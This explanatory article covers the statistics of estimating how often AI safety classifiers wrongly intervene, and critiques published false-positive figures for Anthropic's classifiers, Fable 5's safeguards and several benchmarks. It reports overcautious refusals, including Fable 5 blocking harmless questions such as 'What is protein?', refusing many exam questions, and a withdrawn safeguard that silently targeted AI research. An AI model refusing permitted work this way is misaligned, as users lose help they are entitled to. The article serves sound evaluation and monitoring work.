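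The share of legitimate emails a filter flags can change after its threshold is set. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to score emails for phishing and chose a threshold meant to flag at most 1% of legitimate ones. It flagged 4.0% in the test sample. The tuning sample contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance alone can't explain the gap. The model gave only eleven different scores, and the rate seems to have jumped from 0.8% at one threshold to 4.0% at the next. A conformal threshold set on 2,000 separate legitimate emails flagged 0.8% of legitimate emails, but the share of unwanted emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

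The false-intervention rate can also change when the data comes from a different source. Bista and colleagues calibrated another classifier on legitimate emails from Enron, again with a 1% target, and it flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from a different collection. When they used that second collection for calibration as well, the rate was 1.1%. They recommend freezing the scoring model before calibration and repeating the calibration after every model or prompt change. The false-intervention rate then needs to be measured again too.

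### When to stop collecting

In a fixed sample of 24,000 conversations, the number of wrong flags depends on chance. The evaluator can instead choose the number of wrong flags in advance and collect conversations until that many appear, which statisticians call inverse binomial sampling. The sample then grows if the rate is lower than expected.

Mendo and Hernando (2008), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, show that this method can guarantee relative precision whatever the true rate. With 17 flags, the estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate with 90% confidence. With ten flags, it is within a factor of 1.88 with 95% confidence. Their formula gives 24 flags for a factor of 1.5 at 95% confidence, and the estimate after N conversations is then

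p̂ = 23.36 / (N + 1)

If the 24th wrong flag arrives at conversation 24,000, the estimate is 0.097%, with an interval from 0.065% to 0.146%. Because the run always ends on a flag, dividing 24 by the number of conversations would tend to overstate the rate, so the estimate uses a numerator slightly less than 24.

The expected sample size is 24 divided by the true rate, which gives 24,000 conversations at 0.1%, 48,000 at 0.05% and 240,000 at 0.01%. Because a low rate can require so many conversations, the evaluator should also set a maximum. If the run reaches the maximum first, the exact upper limit is still valid, because reaching it with x or fewer flags is the same event as finding x or fewer flags in a fixed sample of that size.

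The guarantee assumes independent cases. With a design effect of 1.45, the evaluator could allow for dependence by stopping after about 35 wrong flags instead of 24, though this is only an approximation. Experts also have to read the flags as they arrive, because only wrong flags count towards the total. Stopping instead when the ordinary interval first looks narrow enough tends to make the estimate too low, because the interval is more likely to look narrow when the sample happens to contain few flags.

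### Using a pilot to revise the sample size

An evaluator who doesn't know the usable share can start with part of the sample, then recalculate the total. This is called an internal pilot if the early data stay in the final sample. In *An internal pilot design for prospective cancer screening trials with unknown disease prevalence*, Brinton, Ringham and Glueck (2015) proposed an internal pilot for comparing two screening tests when nobody knows how common the disease is. In large samples, revising the size did not increase the risk of finding a difference that isn't there. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* reported a similar result in simulations.

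Suppose the first 500 users supply 5,000 conversations and experts can use half of them instead of the expected 60%. If the unusable conversations are spread evenly across users, five usable conversations remain per user and the design effect is 1.2. The evaluator then needs 28,800 usable conversations, so the total to collect rises from 50,000 to 57,600. This revision is safe if the usable share is unrelated to the flags, because the revision then doesn't depend on how many interventions were wrong.

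The same pilot would contain only two or three wrong flags among its usable conversations, far too few to estimate ρ. Rutterford and colleagues say that even in clinical trials, nobody knows when an interim estimate of ρ becomes stable enough to use. The evaluator should therefore keep the planned range for ρ.

If the developer adjusts the threshold after seeing the pilot results, the pilot conversations become threshold-setting data and the evaluation has to start again with new ones.

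### What to report

Kaur proposes a reporting template for tests that find no harmful outputs, with one completed copy for each model and category of harm. Most of its statistical entries also suit a false-intervention rate. Suppose the two-phase plan runs on 34,800 conversations and experts judge 35 of the 52 flags to be wrong. The report should then include:

- The unit, the population and the definition of benign, here benign conversations on the service during one month, judged by the developer's written policy.
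- The classifier version, its threshold, and confirmation that the evaluation used none of the conversations that set the threshold.
- Exact counts in the same unit: 35 wrong interventions in 34,800 conversations, or 0.101%.
- The grouping: 3,480 users with ten conversations each, and the assumed ρ of 0.05 with the reason for choosing it.
- The exact interval for the actual counts, 0.070% to 0.140%, and separately an interval that allows for clustering, here 0.067% to 0.150% by the Agresti–Coull method.
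- The number of experts who read each flag, the number of disputed or unreadable conversations, and how many of those the classifier flagged.
- The planned sample size and stopping rule, with any changes made after the pilot.
- The counts for each language or topic named in the plan, including those with no wrong flags.

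## What do the published false-positive figures support?

To compute an interval for a published false-positive rate, an outsider needs to know what counts as one case, how many benign cases were tested, and how many of those were flagged. The interval means little without an explanation of how cases were judged benign and how they are grouped. Developers, who have access to real traffic, often publish only a percentage. Benchmark papers usually include both counts but don't sample real traffic.

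### Anthropic's 0.38% and 0.05%

Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025 that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations, a net increase of 19 refusals. If the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.59 points. But a language model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so some refusals can appear or disappear by chance. If 57 appeared and 38 disappeared, the net increase would still be 19, but the interval would run from about zero to 0.76 points. We can't tell from the net increase alone which case is closer to the truth. Clustering by user hardly matters in a random sample of this size from such a large service.

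*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its new system's 0.05% with this 0.38%, which exaggerates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries. The new system's 0.050% is about 32% lower than that, compared with about 87% lower than 0.38%. Two intermediate systems in the same paper refused fewer queries than the new system, 0.038% and 0.036%. The systems guarded different Claude models, so their traffic probably differed too.

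The 0.05% is the share of queries that the classifier would have refused in a shadow deployment in December 2025, when it scored real traffic without affecting users. The paper gives neither the number of queries nor the number of would-be refusals, so outsiders can't compute an interval. At that rate, a million independent queries would have produced 500 refusals and an interval from 0.046% to 0.055%. A month of traffic probably contains far more than a million queries.

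The paper also does not report checking how many refused queries were benign, so the 0.05% is a flag rate and only an upper limit on the false-intervention rate. Experts could estimate the false-intervention rate by reading 300 randomly chosen refusals, which would give the benign share to within about six percentage points.

The same paper shows why a rate measured on one population can't be used for another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the older design and of one intermediate system so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the intermediate system refused 0.038%. They also tested a linear probe, a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations and takes very little compute. With thresholds set at 0.1% on WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers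 did.

### Fable 5's trigger rate and its users' complaints

Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions also comes without counts. In the launch post quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic says the classifiers trigger on requests "related to" one of the covered fields, and many such requests are harmless. The false-intervention rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5% of benign sessions.

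User complaints often concern obviously harmless prompts, but they can't establish a false-positive rate because they don't include the total number of harmless prompts. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published in Understanding AI, reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model but got a normal answer soon afterwards. This shows that the classifiers flagged at least one harmless question at the time. But ten million benign sessions would contain 1,000 wrong interventions at a rate of 0.01% and 500,000 at 5%, and either number would give the press enough examples to report.

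Exam questions have a known total, which allows a refusal rate to be calculated, but they aren't a sample of traffic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. If 93.18% was its accuracy on the questions it answered, it answered 59.6% of the full set and refused 40.4%. Whatever that accuracy was, it refused at most 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly. This rate applies to difficult science questions, most of them in fields the classifiers monitor.

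The website seconds0 published an informal test on 120 exam questions with counts by subject, but fifteen questions per subject are too few to support most comparisons. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 15 of 15 questions in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, and the site concludes that they block introductory biology more. If both subjects had the same underlying rate, a gap this large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. The safeguards blocked none of the fifteen computer security questions, a result compatible with any rate up to 18%.

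### Percentages without a sample size

In October 2026, Anthropic announced self-assessment, a system in which Claude judges a conversation's safety immediately after answering. According to Business Today, a flag marks the conversation for offline review and blocks nothing, so the intervention here is a referral. On Fable 5, the system finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags. For high-priority conversations, the share is 94%, "with a reported false-positive rate of 1%".

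That 1% "false-positive rate" could be the share of benign conversations that are flagged or the share of referrals that are wrong. Suppose 10,000 of ten million conversations are harmful and the system catches 94% of the harmful ones. If it also flags 1% of benign conversations, it makes 99,900 wrong referrals, which is 91% of all its referrals. If instead 1% of its referrals are wrong, it makes about 95 wrong referrals, and the false-intervention rate is roughly a thousand times lower.

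Business Today gives no sample size for the 1% and doesn't explain who decided which conversations were benign. One flag in 100 benign conversations would give an exact interval from 0.03% to 5.4%, while 100 flags in 10,000 would give 0.81% to 1.22%. If the more compute-intensive classifier supplied the labels, a "false positive" only means that the two classifiers disagreed, and an expert might agree with either one.

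A rate of zero without a sample size is even harder to use. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with help from the US National Nuclear Security Administration. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), it caught 94.8% of harmful queries in tests and produced no false positives. If the tests included 100 harmless queries, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 3%, and with 1,000 it would be 0.3%. Anthropic trained and tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, so neither bound would apply to questions from real nuclear researchers, whom developers find hard to tell from people trying to build a bomb.

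Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since urged developers to state statistical uncertainty, check AI graders against human experts and document how they ran their tests. Anthropic also recommends measuring both how often a model rejects harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones.

All these developer figures are Anthropic's, so they can't show whether classifiers at OpenAI or Google intervene wrongly more or less often. A fair comparison would need figures measured in the same unit and at the same stage of the system. OpenAI's biology safeguards, for example, start with a fast filter that only detects the topic, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so a flag from that filter is not yet an intervention.

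### Benchmarks with no false alarms

If a classifier flags none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the upper bound on its false-positive rate is 1.2%. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (July 2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.000 for one of its detectors, which looks for conversations that become harmful over several turns. That detector flagged none of about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, so the upper bound on its rate is 0.3%.

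At the same threshold, this detector flagged 21 of the benchmark's own 120 harmless conversations (17.5%). Those conversations match the harmful ones in topic and length, so they are much harder to classify than ordinary chat. A simpler detector in the paper flagged 72.5% of them, though it too flagged none of the ShareGPT conversations. It separated harmful conversations from harmless ones barely better than chance, so flagging no ordinary chats is weak evidence that a detector works.

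The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0.000 on a larger version of the benchmark, but the researchers measured it on the same 1,000 ShareGPT conversations they had used to choose the threshold of 0.492. At the detector's original threshold of 0.476, the rate was 1.000, so practically all the scores lie between those two thresholds. A small shift in scores after an update could therefore raise the rate from zero to nearly 100%, and a confidence interval doesn't account for that risk.

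Two of the ShareGPT results also differ between the paper's text and its table. For one detector, the rate is 0.000 in the text and 0.600 in the table. For another, it is 11.6% in the text and zero in the table. Both differences are far larger than the sampling error with 1,000 conversations.

### Two models on the same 1,347 controls

*Before You Continue* (2026) tests whether chatbots notice timing rules, such as when a patient must stop drinking before sedation. Its 1,347 controls are requests that break no rule, so a chatbot raises a false alarm if it warns that the user has broken one. The next table gives results for five of the 13 models, with exact intervals that treat the controls as independent.

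| Model | False alarms | Rate | 95% interval | Real violations caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94 | 6.98% | 5.7% to 8.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48 | 3.56% | 2.6% to 4.7% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | 1.11% | 0.62% to 1.83% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 0.97% | 0.51% to 1.64% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 0.07% | 0.002% to 0.41% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o mini has the lowest false-alarm rate because it almost never warns anyone. GPT-5.5 appears slightly better than Gemini 3.7 Flash. Their intervals overlap almost completely, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, especially since both models answered the same controls. A paired comparison can be more sensitive because it uses only the controls on which the models disagree.

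McNemar's test, the usual method for paired results, takes the controls on which only one of the two models raised a false alarm and measures how unevenly they split between the models. The totals alone, 15 false alarms for Gemini and 13 for GPT-5.5, are enough to show that the test can't find a difference between them. The evidence of a difference would be strongest if Gemini raised all 13 of GPT-5.5's false alarms plus two more, but two disagreements would both fall on the same side half the time by chance. If the models shared no false alarms, the split would be 15 to 13, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 85% of the time.

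If the observed rates were exactly right, it would take many more controls to show that the models' false-positive rates differ. Six disagreements are enough for significance at the 5% level if the same model raises the false alarm each time, and about 4,000 controls would produce six on average. If the two models never raised a false alarm on the same control, it would take about 36,000 controls to have an even chance of detecting the difference.

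Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are easier to tell apart. Even if they shared no false alarms, the split of 94 to 48 would be 3.9 standard errors from an even one. But the controls come from at most 128 templates, so each template supplies at least ten controls on average. If the differences between the models had a correlation of 0.3 within templates, the design effect would be about 3.9 and the gap would shrink to just under two standard errors. The paper's intervals account for this by resampling whole templates. Its overall rate, 342 false alarms in 17,511 replies, is also less precise than it would be if the replies were independent, because 13 models replied to the same 1,347 controls.

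Which controls are included also affects the rates. The researchers removed 913 easy controls, in which the timing was far from the limit. If they had kept them and GPT-5.5 had raised no false alarms on them, its false-positive rate would have been 0.58% instead of 0.97%.

The labels behind these rates may also be wrong. A simple rule cleared replies that didn't mention timing, and language models then decided which of the rest were false alarms. A human annotator agreed with the recorded label on 22 of 30 control replies from a smaller companion set, a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.33. The annotator saw false alarms in some replies that had been labelled correct, so the paper warns that its rates may be too low. If just 1% of GPT-5.5's other 1,334 replies were missed false alarms, the model's true count would be about twice the published 13.

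### What very large traffic samples settle

A developer with 100 million queries and a flag rate of 0.05% has 50,000 flags. If the flags are independent, the relative half-width is under 1%. Even a design effect of 100 would raise it only to about 9%. With that much data, a developer can track the flag rate closely and compare it across languages or subjects, even those that make up a small part of the traffic.

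A large sample can't show how many of the flags are wrong, and that uncertainty now matters far more than sampling error. The false-intervention rate is 0.005% if a tenth of the 50,000 flags are on harmless queries, and 0.045% if nine-tenths are.

The two flag rates use different units and come from classifiers with different scopes, so they can't show how much stricter Anthropic became. If a session has twenty queries, the rate of 0.05% per query that Cunningham and colleagues report corresponds to between 0.05% and 1% per session, which is 5 to 100 times lower than Fable 5's 5% per session. Their classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the Fable 5 classifiers also cover cybersecurity and distillation.

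Clustering can still matter when a few customers produce most of the flags. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate for another Fable 5 safeguard, which silently targeted some AI research and which Anthropic later withdrew after protests. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic and exactly 0.1% of them were affected, the safeguard would change 30% of the affected organisations' traffic, and ρ within organisations would be about 0.3. A sample of 1,000 organisations would have a 37% chance of including none of the affected ones, no matter how many queries it contained.

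A developer that counts every query in a month avoids this problem for that month, but not for a prediction about the next one.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a count of this size. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters' blocking for contractors. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. That is nine flags per million chats, with a relative half-width of about 6% if the flags are independent.

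But 757 of those transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams. If the 133 million are all contractor chats, only the other 440 should be counted, which gives 3.3 per million. That would lower the rate by 63%, about eleven times the half-width of the sampling interval. Both rates include flags on content that may have been harmful, so neither measures how often the classifier wrongly intervened.

The same setting had also stopped the system from recording its flags. An evaluator who relied on the logs would have found no flags in 133 million chats, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about two in 100 million.
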